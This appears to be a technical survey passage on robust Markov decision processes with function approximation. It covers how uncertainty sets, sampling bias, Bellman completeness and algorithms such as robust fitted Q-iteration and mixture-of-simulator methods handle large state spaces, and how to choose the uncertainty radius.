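We can reproduce this by adding a state C, with its own weight, to the two-state example. States 1 and 2 now lead to state 1 with probability 0.9 and to C with probability 0.1, and C always leads to state 2. Nature can raise the probability of C to 0.3 but can change nothing else. The weights still grow by about 6% per round, because C passes on the extrapolated value of state 2. A terminal state cannot pass on such an error because it has no successor.

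Grid cells that don't overlap, nearest-neighbour averages and kernel smoothing avoid the mismatch because they set each state's value to an average of fitted targets. An average cannot exceed the largest of its inputs, so these projections don't increase the largest error, and Tamar and colleagues note that the iteration then converges for any uncertainty set. But these methods need data near every relevant state, which is impractical in the ten-dimensional robot arm problem.

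### Minimising the Bellman error directly

A planner could avoid the iteration by searching for weights $w$ that make $V_w$ and $T^\pi V_w$ as close as possible. In an ordinary MDP with a fixed policy and linear features, the difference between them (the Bellman residual) is linear in $w$, so its average square is convex and every local minimum is global. In a robust MDP, the worst case is a minimum of linear functions, so the residual is a curved or kinked function of $w$ and its square may not be convex.

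For instance, let state A have feature 0, B feature 1 and C feature −1. A leads to B or C, with probabilities that nature chooses freely, and both lead back to A. The rewards are 1 in A, 0.2 in B and 0 in C, and $\gamma=0.9$. Nature always picks the lower of $w$ and $-w$, which is $-|w|$. If the nominal kernel makes B and C equally likely, the average squared residual is

$$\tfrac12\,(0.9\,|w|-1)^2+\tfrac14\,(w-0.2)^2+\tfrac14\,w^2.$$

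Its global minimum is 0.23, at $w=0.55$, but it also has a local minimum of 0.33 at $w=-0.44$. Gradient descent with small steps converges to this local minimum if it starts from a negative weight. Roy and colleagues minimise a related objective, the residual after projection, and can guarantee only a local minimum.

### Worst cases estimated from samples are too high

So far the planner has computed each worst case exactly. In a large problem, it has to estimate the worst case from sampled next states. The natural method is to treat the observed frequencies as the nominal distribution, but this estimate is biased whenever the worst case is a nonlinear function of that distribution.

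Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, each with probability ½, and no state is worth less than 0. Each uncertainty set's radius is chosen to make the true worst-case value 0.4. The table gives the average estimate for different numbers of samples.

| Uncertainty set | 1 sample | 2 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination, $R=0.2$ | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Total variation, $\rho=0.1$ | 0.450 | 0.425 | 0.400 |
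| Chi-square, radius 0.04 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.406 |

For total variation, the worst case is $\max(p-0.1,\,0)$, where $p$ is the probability of the better state. A single sample gives $p=1$ or $p=0$, and the resulting estimates, 0.9 and 0, average to 0.45. If these are the only two states and they are 1 apart, a Wasserstein set of radius 0.1 gives the same numbers. A chi-square set can only reweight observed outcomes, so with one sample it allows no change, and the estimate is the nominal average.

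For these sets, sampling error can only bias the estimated worst-case value upward, which is the unsafe direction. Their dual forms maximise over a number such as the cap $\tau$. A planner who chooses $\tau$ after seeing the sample fits it to the noise, and the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. Fixing $\tau$ in advance makes the total variation estimate unbiased for that $\tau$, but the best $\tau$ differs between state-action pairs. Zhou and colleagues consider it prohibitive to solve for a separate dual variable at each state when the state space is large.

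Ten samples nearly remove the bias in this example, but a robot with a continuous state almost never returns to exactly the same state, so one sample per state and action is normal unless a simulator can be reset at will. The bias also builds up over time. At $\gamma=0.99$, an excess of 0.05 in every worst-case step raises the computed value by about 5.

More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, 2025) traces the chi-square bias to a square root in the dual form. One transition gives an unbiased estimate of the quantity under the root but not of the root itself. Huang and colleagues note that fitting a model of the nominal kernel first also leaves a bias, which ordinary regression does not remove.

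### What contamination avoids

Contamination avoids the sampling bias because its worst case is linear in the nominal distribution, but it doesn't automatically avoid the norm mismatch. Nature can still make transitions to state 2 more frequent than they are in the data, and with $R=0.2$ the weight in the two-state example grows by 7% per round. But if the radius is constant and rewards depend only on the state and action, the planner can drop the minimum and fit $U$, the ordinary value function with the smaller discount factor. The weight then shrinks by 26% per round. For a fixed policy, the squared residual is also convex again. Choosing the best action at each step brings back both difficulties, but only to the extent that they occur in ordinary reinforcement learning.

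Dropping the minimum also removes the norm mismatch for total variation sets under the same restrictions. The remaining worst case has discount factor $\gamma(1-\rho)$ and raises no probability by more than a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$. These multiply to $\gamma$, so the density-ratio condition holds with $\beta=\gamma$ for any radius below 1. The sampling bias and the non-convex residual remain, because the mean of the worst outcomes is still nonlinear. Wasserstein sets have no equivalent shortcut, because how much nature can lower the value depends on where each next state lies.

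### What later work assumes instead

One option is to keep the uncertainty set small. Zhou and colleagues designed two kinds of set that allow unbiased estimates, but their proofs of contraction require a radius of order $1-\gamma$. For one of them, the simulator draws two next states and nature shifts up to $\delta$ of probability from the better one to the worse one. The proof requires $\delta<(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, which is 0.005 at $\gamma=0.99$. In the example with outcomes 1 and 0, a set that small lowers the value of 0.5 by at most 0.0025. Their robot simulations used $\delta=1/6$, which meets the condition only for discount factors below 0.75. The resulting policies were more robust than the ordinary ones, but the theorem doesn't account for this.

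A set of this size lets nature change the outcome only about once per effective horizon. That may be enough to cover small estimation errors, but not a robot whose joints are permanently stiffer than in the simulator.

Another assumption is Bellman completeness, which requires that applying the robust Bellman operator to any function in the chosen class gives another function in the class. The fit then reproduces every update exactly, so the iteration is ordinary robust value iteration and converges in the largest-error norm. Bellman completeness is much stronger than requiring the class to contain the true value function. In the two-state example, the class contains the true value function, at $w=0$, but the update of −1.287 in both states is not of the form $(w,2w)$.

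Completeness is harder to achieve in robust problems than in ordinary ones. Suppose that from a state $x$ between 0 and 1, the next state is worth 1 with probability $x$ and 0 otherwise. The nominal average is $x$, which is linear. The contamination worst case, $(1-R)x$, is also linear, but the total variation worst case, $\max(x-\rho,0)$, has a kink. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, note that common function classes are not closed under robust Bellman operators. Adding features doesn't easily fix this, because the class must also contain the update of every function added. Huang and colleagues require only that a neural network class can approximate the updates closely, but they need smoothness assumptions to show that it does.

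Li and colleagues restrict the shape of the uncertainty set instead of its size. The modeller supplies a finite number of kernels, such as simulators for low, normal and peak demand, and nature mixes them in each state. Once nature's mixing rule is fixed, the planner can simulate the resulting kernel and evaluate the policy on data from it, which removes the mismatch. Their guarantee holds for any discount factor and for kernels that differ a lot, up to the function approximation error. But the modeller needs a simulator for every scenario, instead of the single one needed for a ball around the nominal kernel, and the policy has no guarantee against a kernel that is not a mixture of the listed scenarios.

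## Which methods work in large or continuous state spaces?

With contamination sets, the planner can run any ordinary reinforcement learning method in a large state space by using the discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$, provided the radius $R$ is constant and rewards depend only on the state and action. Total variation and Wasserstein sets are harder because each state-action pair has its own dual variable, and the planner may see each pair only once. Some methods learn all the dual variables together by regression. Others replace the set with one whose worst case has a simple formula, or draw the missing samples from several simulators or a learned model.

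### Learning the total variation threshold by regression

Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022) introduced robust fitted Q-iteration in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*. The method uses a fixed data set of transitions $(s_i,a_i,r_i,s_i')$ whose next states come from the nominal kernel. The uncertainty set is a total variation ball of radius $\rho$, and the system has a fail state, so the lowest value is zero.

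The best cap $\tau$ in the dual form is a quantile of the next-state value. The algorithm learns this cap as a function $g(s,a)$ fitted to all the data at once, which amounts to quantile regression, instead of searching for it separately at each state-action pair.

1. Start with $Q_0=0$.
2. For each transition, compute the next-state value $v_i=\max_b Q_k(s_i',b)$.
3. Choose the function $g_k$ that maximises the average of $\min(v_i,\,g(s_i,a_i))-\rho\,g(s_i,a_i)$.
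4. Fit $Q_{k+1}$ by least squares to the targets

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\big(\min(v_i,\,g_k(s_i,a_i))-\rho\,g_k(s_i,a_i)\big).$$

5. After $K$ rounds, take the action with the highest $Q_K$ in each state.

One fit can replace the separate searches because, if the fitted function can take any value at each state-action pair, maximising the average of the dual form also maximises it at every pair. In the four-state example with $\rho=0.1$, the right cap for action A is 10. Without the reward and discount, the targets for A are then 9, 5 and −1 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and they average to the correct value of 7.2.

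The estimated worst case depends on how flexible $g$ is. Suppose half the data come from action A and half from action B, and $g$ must be a constant. The best constant is 10, which is right for A but gives B a value of 7.1 instead of 7.29, so the planner wrongly chooses A. If $g$ can fit every transition separately, it equals $v_i$ each time, and A's average rises to the contamination value of 7.38. A rigid class of functions therefore makes the worst case too low, and an overly flexible one makes it too high, which is unsafe.

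For rewards between 0 and 1, Panaganti and colleagues proved that with probability at least $1-2\delta$ the final policy's robust value falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^K}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\sqrt C\,\big(\sqrt{6\varepsilon_c}+\gamma\,\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}\big)}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{16}{\rho(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{18\,C\log(2|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The first term comes from stopping after $K$ rounds. The last comes from using only $N$ transitions to choose among $|\mathcal F|$ candidate value functions and $|\mathcal G|$ candidate threshold functions. The middle term remains even with unlimited data. It depends on $\varepsilon_c$, the mean squared error with which the class of value functions can reproduce a robust Bellman update, and on $\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}$, the corresponding loss from restricting $g$. This term can be large. At $\gamma=0.99$,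 with $C=1$ and a perfect threshold class, $\varepsilon_c=10^{-6}$ adds 24 to the bound, while the maximum possible return is 100.

The constant $C$ measures coverage. Under the nominal kernel, no policy may visit any state-action pair more than $\sqrt C$ times as often as that pair appears in the data. Because of the fail state, the data need to cover only the nominal kernel, even though the policy has to withstand others. Capping two value functions $u$ and $v$ at the same $\tau$ cannot widen the gap between them, so their worst cases differ by at most $\mathbb{E}_{\bar p}|u-v|$, an average under the nominal kernel. This bound also removes the norm mismatch that can make robust value iteration diverge.

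Panaganti and colleagues consider the fail state a mild assumption because many systems have one. A planner who wants only the policy can often add an artificial one, as explained above.

### Learning while acting

A fixed data set may leave out states that a good robust policy would visit. Ghosh and colleagues let the learner collect its own data by acting in the nominal environment for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. Their algorithm, RFL-$\phi$, covers total variation, chi-square and Kullback–Leibler sets. It keeps a set of candidate value functions, initially the whole class.

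1. Pick the remaining candidate that predicts the highest value at the starting state, and follow its best actions for one episode.
2. Add the observed transitions to the data.
3. For each remaining candidate for the next step's values, fit the dual variables as functions of state and action, and compute the robust Bellman targets.
4. Remove every candidate for the current step whose squared error against those targets exceeds the smallest achievable error by more than a set tolerance.

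Picking the most optimistic candidate makes the learner explore. If the prediction is right, the policy is good; otherwise, the new data help to rule the candidate out. At the end, the algorithm returns one of the $K$ policies it followed, chosen at random.

Ghosh and colleagues proved a bound on regret, the total robust value lost over all episodes compared with the optimal robust policy. Up to logarithms and an error from the class of dual functions, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{dH^2B^2K}$, where $B$ bounds the terms in the dual form, so the average loss per episode falls like $1/\sqrt K$.

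The number $d$, called the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, replaces the coverage constant. It is the greatest possible length of a sequence of situations in which, for each situation, some candidate has a noticeable average error there but only small errors in all the earlier ones. In the tabular case, $d$ is at most on the order of the number of state-action pairs. In suitable linear models, it is on the order of the number of features, regardless of the number of states.

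The proof requires the value class to reproduce every robust Bellman update exactly. It also requires that nature never send the process to a next state that the nominal kernel cannot reach, because otherwise the learner could need exponentially many samples to learn what happens there. Chi-square and Kullback–Leibler sets meet this condition automatically, but total variation sets need an extra assumption.

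This algorithm is harder to run than robust fitted Q-iteration. Steps 3 and 4 go through every remaining candidate and fit separate dual functions for each, which is impossible to do as written for a class of neural networks. The theorem bounds the number of episodes the learner needs but not the computation per episode.

### Two sets designed for sampling

The two sets that Zhou and colleagues designed need only one or two sampled next states for an unbiased estimate of the worst case. In the double-sampling set described above, nature shifts up to $\delta$ of probability from the better of two simulated next states to the worse. If their values are $v_1$ and $v_2$, the worst case is

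$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12(v_1+v_2)-\delta\,|v_1-v_2|\Big].$$

The penalty is proportional to the average difference between two independent outcomes. For action A in the four-state example, this difference is 2.76, so A is worth $8.2-0.276=7.92$ at $\delta=0.1$. Action B always leads to the same state, so it keeps its nominal value of 8.1. The planner switches from A to B once $\delta$ exceeds 0.036. To use this set, the planner needs a simulator that can return to the same state and draw a second outcome. The set does not protect against errors in a deterministic transition.

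The second set uses an integral probability metric, which measures the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in their averages over a class $\mathcal F$ of test functions:

$$d_{\mathcal F}(p,\bar p)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(\mathbb{E}_p[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\bar p}[f]\big).$$

*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) notes that $d_{\mathcal F}$ is the total variation distance when $\mathcal F$ consists of all functions with values between 0 and 1, and the Wasserstein distance of order 1 when $\mathcal F$ consists of all functions with slope at most 1.

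Zhou and colleagues instead build the test functions from the features of the value function. Write the approximate value as $V_w(s)=w_0+\phi(s)^\top w$, and let $\mathcal F$ contain the functions $\phi(s)^\top\xi$ with $\|\xi\|\le1$. The distance between two distributions is then the distance between their average features. If nature can change the average features by at most $\rho$, it can lower the expected value by at most $\rho\|w\|$, so

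$$\min_{p:\,d_{\mathcal F}(p,\bar p)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_p[V_w]=\mathbb{E}_{\bar p}[V_w]-\rho\,\|w\|,$$

provided that some distribution over states has the required average features. Otherwise the right-hand side is a lower bound. For example, if the value is $5+3x+4y$ for a position $x$ and a speed $y$, the penalty at $\rho=0.1$ is 0.5. The constant $w_0$ does not enter the penalty because it raises the value of every state equally. The minimisation has disappeared, and the term that remains is linear in the nominal distribution, so a single next state gives an unbiased estimate.

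If every test function has slope at most 1, this set contains the Wasserstein ball of the same radius, and $\rho\|w\|$ penalizes the steepest slope that $V_w$ can have.

The algorithm for both sets is a robust natural actor–critic. An actor–critic method alternates between a critic, which estimates the value of the current policy, and an actor, which improves the policy.

1. Run the current policy in the nominal simulator and compute a robust target at each visited state and action.
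2. Adjust the critic's weights towards the targets by temporal-difference learning.
3. Shift the policy towards the actions with higher estimated robust values, limiting the change in action probabilities rather than in the policy's parameters.

Zhou and colleagues proved that this method converges to the optimal robust policy, up to the function approximation error, when the radius is of order $1-\gamma$. Their proof gives an explicit bound for any finite number of steps.

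If the radius is constant, rewards depend only on the state and action, and the critic is linear, the penalty on the weights lowers the computed guarantee without changing the policy. I think this drawback matters more than the small radius. The penalty lowers every target by the same amount, so fitting a fixed policy changes only the constant $w_0$, which falls by $\gamma\rho\|w\|/(1-\gamma)$, and the critic ranks the actions exactly as an ordinary critic would. Contamination, by contrast, can change the policy through its smaller discount factor. For the penalty to affect the choice of action, the radius would have to vary by state or action.

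The level of the value still matters when the policy has to meet constraints, because a policy that just meets a safety threshold under the nominal kernel may miss it after the penalty is subtracted. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* uses the penalty in this setting. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) includes Zhou and colleagues' critic as one of its interchangeable modules for estimating robust values.

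With neural networks, the penalty becomes an approximation. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* penalises all the network's parameters except the last layer's bias. This can change the shape of the fitted function, and hence the policy, but it no longer computes the worst case over a definite uncertainty set. For example, in a network with rectified linear units, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves every output unchanged but generally changes the penalty.

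### Mixing several simulators

A small radius is a poor fit for a warehouse whose demand may double in peak season. The mixture sets of Li and colleagues allow large changes, provided that the modeller can simulate them. Given $K$ simulators with kernels $P_1,\dots,P_K$, nature chooses weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$ in each state, and the next state follows

$$\sum_{k=1}^K w_k\,P_k(\cdot\mid s,a).$$

The weights are non-negative, sum to 1 and may have to satisfy further constraints. They are the same for every action in a state, so the set is s-rectangular and the planner may need to randomise over actions.

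In the inventory example, the state consists of the stock on hand and the outstanding orders at several stages of a supply chain, and the action is how much to order at each stage. Customer demand follows a Poisson distribution with an unknown rate. The modeller lists a few plausible rates, such as one per season, and each rate defines one simulator.

Li and colleagues argue that this is easier to set up than a divergence ball. Someone who knows how far the demand rate might be off can't readily translate that error into a Kullback–Leibler radius. An increase of 1 in the rate corresponds to a divergence of 0.39 if the rate starts at 1, but 0.005 if it starts at 100. A shared demand model also links the actions, so the modeller doesn't have to decide how errors in different actions relate.

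The set does not contain a Poisson distribution for every rate between the listed ones. An equal mixture of Poisson demands with rates 5 and 15 has mean 10 but variance 35, whereas Poisson demand with rate 10 has variance 10. The demand distribution can also differ between states, for example peak demand when stock is low and low demand when the warehouse is full, so the worst case can be worse than any single season.

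The algorithm needs samples from each simulator but no formula for its kernel. To evaluate a fixed policy, it proceeds as follows.

1. Fix nature's mixing rule. In each visited state, draw a simulator from nature's weights and an action from the policy, and let that simulator produce the next state.
2. From these runs, estimate by temporal-difference learning with linear features the value $Q(s,a,k)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ when simulator $k$ produces the next state.
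3. Shift nature's weights in each state towards the simulators with the lowest values, averaged over the policy's actions. If all mixtures are allowed, each weight is proportional to $e^{-G_k(s)/\lambda}$, where $G_k(s)$ is a weighted sum of the estimates so far and $\lambda$ controls how sharply nature reacts.
4. Repeat, and return a weighted average of the estimates.

The program computes nature's weights only when it visits a state, so it never stores a table of them. To improve the policy, it solves a small zero-sum game in each visited state, with the actions as rows and the simulators as columns. Suppose a small order is worth 8 under low demand and 4 under peak demand, and a large order is worth 5 and 7. The best single choice is the large order, which guarantees 5. Choosing the small order with probability 1/3 and the large order otherwise guarantees an expected value of 6.

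Li and colleagues proved that on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal robust value with high probability. This dependence on $\varepsilon$ is the best possible, because ordinary MDPs already require it.

The guarantee does, however, depend heavily on the features. If they can approximate every relevant value function to within $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$, the theorem covers only accuracies of

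$$\varepsilon\ge\frac{128\,D^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}\,\varepsilon_{\text{approx}},$$

where $D\ge1$ measures how much more often the process can visit some states than a reference distribution would. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $D=1$, coming within 1 of the optimum requires features accurate to about eight billionths. The theorem thus allows any discount factor but promises little for long horizons unless the features are almost exact. The proof also assumes a finite number of actions, features that don't duplicate one another, and a process that forgets its starting state quickly under every policy and mixing rule.

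A continuous range of conditions requires one more approximation. In a drone example, wind speed, direction and gustiness vary during flight, and the uncertainty set allows any distribution of wind conditions within a divergence ball around the forecast. Li and colleagues draw $K$ wind conditions from the forecast and treat each as a simulator. If the problem is smooth enough, the error falls like $1/\sqrt K$ and grows polynomially with the number of wind parameters, regardless of the size of the state space. The drone's kernel can differ from the forecast only in ways that wind can produce. This is usually an advantage, but it leaves the policy unprotected against a faulty rotor.

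### Searching for the worst nearby state

Li and colleagues leave Wasserstein sets to future work. In a large state space, the difficulty is the inner minimisation of the dual form, which looks for the state $y$ with the lowest total of value and transport cost. Deep learning methods usually replace this search with a few gradient steps:

1. Draw a next state $z$ from the nominal simulator or the data, and set $y=z$.
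2. Move $y$ downhill on the sum of the value $V(y)$ and the transport cost, which is the dual variable $\eta$ times the distance from $z$ or its square.
3. Use the result in place of the inner minimum in the target for $z$.
4. Raise $\eta$ if the average cost of the moves exceeds the set's limit, and lower it otherwise.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint*, Hou and colleagues (2020) used this link between disturbed kernels and disturbed states to design an actor–critic algorithm.

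This search can be exact for a Wasserstein distance of order 2 and a smooth value function. If the curvature of $V$ is at most $M$ in every direction, the function $V(y)+\eta\|y-z\|^2$ is convex whenever $\eta\ge M/2$, and gradient descent then finds its global minimum. This condition is easier to meet for small radii, which lead to a large $\eta$. For larger radii, keeping $\eta$ above $M/2$ still gives a valid lower bound. The argument fails for networks with rectified linear units, whose kinks have unlimited curvature.

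Suppose the value of position $y$ is $5+5\cos y$ and the nominal next state is always 1, which is worth 7.70. With a radius of 0.5, nature moves the state to 1.5, where the value is 5.35. Gradient descent finds this worst case because $\eta$ is about 5, which is greater than $M/2 = 2.5$. A slope penalty instead subtracts the radius times the size of the gradient at position 1, which gives 5.60. This overstates the guaranteed value because the function gets steeper between 1 and 1.5. Slope penalties take even less computation than gradient descent, but they give the exact worst case only if the value is linear over the distance that nature can move the state.

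A different approximation draws many candidate states $y_j$ at random and takes a soft minimum. If $X_j$ is the value plus transport cost of the $j$-th of $m$ candidates, the soft minimum is

$$-\kappa\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m e^{-X_j/\kappa}\Big).$$

In *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning*, Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025) regularise the worst-case step in a related way. They adapt a standard deep Q-learning algorithm using the Sinkhorn distance, a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance. Smoothing makes the target easy to compute and differentiate, but it replaces the minimum with a soft minimum, which is never below the true one. If one candidate in 100 has a total of 0 and the rest have 10, the soft minimum is 4.6 at $\kappa=1$ and 0.46 at $\kappa=0.1$. Lowering $\kappa$ doesn't help if no candidate is near the worst state.

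*On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines its uncertainty set with a fixed list of neighbours for each state rather than a Wasserstein radius. Instead of searching the neighbours explicitly, the method trains a second learner, the pessimistic agent, on the negative of the ordinary reward, so it learns to steer towards bad states. From each visited state, the program samples two next states from the nominal simulator, one using the robust agent's action and the other using the pessimistic agent's action.

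This method works in continuous state spaces and keeps nature from choosing states that no action could reach. But the pessimistic agent seeks the state from which a saboteur could do the most harm later, while the worst-case step requires the state with the lowest value under the robust policy, and these may differ. For example, the edge of a cliff may be harmless under a policy that steps back, even though a saboteur could step off it. I would therefore treat the method as a heuristic for finding bad neighbouring states rather than as a solution of a Wasserstein problem.

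### Generating next states from a learned model

A single observed next state gives a biased estimate of most worst cases, but a learned model can supply as many next states as the planner wants. Huang and colleagues use a conditional diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a sample step by step. Here it generates possible next states for a given state and action. Their actor–critic method handles Wasserstein, total variation, Kullback–Leibler and chi-square sets:

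1. Fit the diffusion model once to a fixed set of transitions from the nominal system.
2. Run the current policy in the nominal system and record $n$ pairs of states and actions.
3. For each pair, generate $m$ next states from the model and compute the robust target from them with the dual form for the chosen set.
4. Fit the critic to these targets.
5. Train a second diffusion model to generate actions. It learns from the current policy's actions, weighted by $e^{Q/\lambda}$, so that actions with higher estimated robust values become more likely. Mix in some uniformly random actions, and return to step 2.

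Step 4 needs care because the targets $Y(Q)$ depend on the critic $Q$ that the program is fitting. Simply minimising the squared error would favour critics whose targets happen to be less noisy. Huang and colleagues therefore subtract the error of the best competing function $O$ on the same targets:

$$\min_Q\max_O\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\big(Q(s_i,a_i)-Y_i(Q)\big)^2-\big(O(s_i,a_i)-Y_i(Q)\big)^2\Big].$$

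The noise adds equally to both squares on average, so it cancels. The bias from estimating a worst case with only $m$ next states remains, but shrinks as $m$ grows.

Errors in the learned model remain, and the four sets differ in how much they matter. Suppose values lie between 0 and 100, and the learned next-state distribution is within total variation distance 0.01 of the true nominal one. Huang and colleagues prove that the worst-case expected value is then off by at most 1 for total variation and Wasserstein sets. For chi-square sets, their bound grows with the square root of the distance and is on the order of 10 in this example for a moderate radius. For Kullback–Leibler sets, part of the error bound falls only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so their final result requires exponentially large samples.

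With large enough samples for the model and the targets, and with $d$ state and action dimensions in total, the expected loss in robust value falls at the rate

$$n^{-2/((d+2)(d+3))},$$

up to logarithms. If the state and the action are single numbers, $d=2$, and halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many observations per round. For the robot arm with ten state variables and, say, five motor commands, $d=15$, and it takes about $10^{46}$ times as many. Real problems may be far easier than this general bound suggests, but the theorem gives no practical assurance for such a robot.

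The assumptions are also strong. The nominal next-state density must be smooth and stay above a positive constant over the whole state space, so the system must be able to jump from any state to near any other in one step. This rules out deterministic systems and most robots. The fixed data must cover the states and actions that each new policy visits.

For total variation and Wasserstein sets, the targets still contain minima over the entire state space. Huang and colleagues define these as exact minima but give no method for finding them, and leave numerical tests to future work. Chi-square and Kullback–Leibler targets use only the generated next states, so a program can compute them directly. Cui and colleagues (2026) also combine a learned generative model with a Kullback–Leibler set in DR-SAC, but their objective adds a reward for randomness in the policy.

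Instead of a diffusion model, a learner can use a Gaussian process, a regression method that predicts the next state with a margin of error. The learner can use that margin to decide where to collect more data. Huang and colleagues report that Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues (2024) combine such active learning with total variation, Kullback–Leibler and chi-square sets in continuous state spaces. The approach relies on structure in the unknown dynamics, and a total variation set still requires the minimum over all states, which a learned model does not by itself provide.

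### The methods side by side

The table includes contamination for comparison and lists the main assumption behind each method.

| Uncertainty set | How the method computes the worst case | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| R-contamination | Runs an ordinary algorithm with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$ | Constant radius; rewards depend only on state and action |
| Total variation, fixed data | Learns the threshold as a function by regression | Fail state; data that cover every policy under the nominal kernel; value class nearly closed under robust updates |
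| Total variation, chi-square or Kullback–Leibler, learning while acting | Fits dual functions for each candidate value function | Value class exactly closed under robust updates; nature stays within the nominal support |
| Double-sampling | Compares two simulated next states | Resettable simulator; radius of order $1-\gamma$ |
| Integral probability metric with linear features | Subtracts the radius times the size of the weights | Value linear in the features; radius of order $1-\gamma$ |
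| Mixture of $K$ simulators | Learns which simulators are worst in each state | A simulator for every scenario; very accurate linear features |
| Wasserstein | Moves sampled next states downhill on value plus transport cost | Order 2, smooth value function and small radius; otherwise approximate |
| Chi-square or Kullback–Leibler, learned model | Applies the dual form to generated next states | Every region reachable in one step; exponentially large samples for Kullback–Leibler |
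| Total variation or Wasserstein, learned model | Applies the dual form to generated next states and searches all states | Every region reachable in one step; exact minimisation over the state space |

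## How much data is needed, and how is the radius chosen?

The methods so far take the radius as given. A planner may choose it to cover estimation error, which shrinks as data accumulate, or to protect against a deployment environment that differs from the one that produced the data. More data will not remove that difference, so the two purposes require different radii.

### Covering estimation error

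Suppose the data come from the same system in which the policy will run. At one state-action pair, the planner observes $n$ independent next states and centres a total variation set on their frequencies $\hat p$. The radius should be large enough that the set contains the true distribution $p$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

1. The total variation distance is the largest value of $\hat p(E)-p(E)$ over all events $E$. With $S$ possible next states, there are $2^S$ events.
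2. For any one event, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits the probability that the frequency exceeds the true probability by $\rho$ or more to $e^{-2n\rho^2}$.
3. The probability that this happens for at least one event is therefore at most $2^S e^{-2n\rho^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{S\log 2+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With ten possible next states, 1,000 samples and $\delta=0.05$, the radius is 0.070. To cover 10,000 state-action pairs at once, the planner divides $\delta$ by 10,000, which raises the radius to 0.098. If each action could lead to any of 1,000 states, the radius would be 0.59, and bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 35,000 samples per pair.

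The radius can change which action the planner chooses. In the four-state example, the total variation planner prefers action B at radii above 0.053 and action A below that. If the observed frequencies match the nominal probabilities, the planner needs about 1,170 observations of each action before a set with 95% coverage is small enough for it to switch to A.

A radius chosen this way is usually larger than necessary, because the set has to cover errors in the probability of every event, while the plan depends on only one value function. For a value function fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in all 10,000 expected next-state values by 0.078 times the range of values, however many next states are possible. With 1,000 possible next states, the confidence set lets nature lower an expected value by up to 0.59 times the range. The planner can't simply use the 0.078 bound,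 because it computes its value function from the same data instead of fixing it in advance.

R-contamination sets are poorly suited to covering estimation error. They contain the true distribution only if $p(s')\ge(1-R)\,\hat p(s')$ for every next state. If a state with true probability 0.001 appears twice in 1,000 samples, $R$ must be at least 0.5. Kullback–Leibler and chi-square sets cannot contain the true distribution if it gives positive probability to a next state that is missing from the sample.

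### What coverage guarantees in the true system

Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, studies systems whose next state is a known function of the state, the action and random noise. The planner observes $N$ independent draws of the noise and builds an uncertainty set around their empirical distribution. If the set contains the true distribution, the robust policy earns at least its robust value in the true system from every starting state. A single noise distribution governs all transitions, so the planner doesn't have to divide $\delta$ among state-action pairs. Ramani and Ghate obtained similar guarantees earlier for finite state spaces.

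An ordinary plan computed from the same data has no such guarantee. Ramani constructed a small MDP in which the probability that the ordinary policy earns at least its estimated value is 0.5 for every odd sample size and at most 0.75 for any sample size. More data make the estimate more accurate, but it is still too high about half the time.

If the noise is continuous, a total variation set centered at the empirical distribution cannot contain the true distribution at any radius below 1. The sample points have probability 1 under the empirical distribution and 0 under the true one, so the distance between the two is always 1. A Wasserstein set can contain the true distribution with high probability, but the radius it needs shrinks only like $N^{-1/m}$ for $N$ samples in $m\ge3$ dimensions.

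Sample points scattered over a ten-dimensional unit cube leave gaps on the order of $N^{-1/10}$ wide, which is 0.50 for a thousand points and 0.25 for a million. The true distribution has probability inside these gaps, and that probability has to move about the width of a gap to reach a sample point. Halving the radius therefore takes 1,024 times as much data in ten dimensions, compared with four times as much in one.

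If the radius shrinks to zero while the set still contains the true distribution, the robust policy's value approaches the true optimum. Ramani also bounds the loss for a finite sample, under Lipschitz conditions like those of Neufeld and Sester. With $\gamma=0.9$, rewards between 0 and 1, and both Lipschitz constants equal to 1, the loss is at most $400\rho$. The maximum possible return is then 10, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 takes a radius of 0.0025. With six-dimensional noise, that radius requires on the order of $400^6\approx4\times10^{15}$ samples.

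These numbers make the formal radius unusable for most high-dimensional problems. The error of a sample average for a fixed value function falls like $N^{-1/2}$ in any dimension, so a much smaller radius is often enough. A planner can look for one by testing several radii on held-out data, but then loses the coverage guarantee.

### Protecting against a different environment

To protect against a change in the environment, the planner has to judge how large that change could be. Suppose a pump fails with probability 0.01 per step in the test facility and engineers expect at most 0.05 in the field. A total variation radius of 0.04 covers this change. If the planner estimated the test facility's probabilities from 1,000 samples with ten possible next states, sampling error requires a further radius of 0.07. By the triangle inequality, a radius of $0.04+0.07=0.11$ covers both. A larger sample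 reduces only the 0.07, so the total falls towards 0.04.

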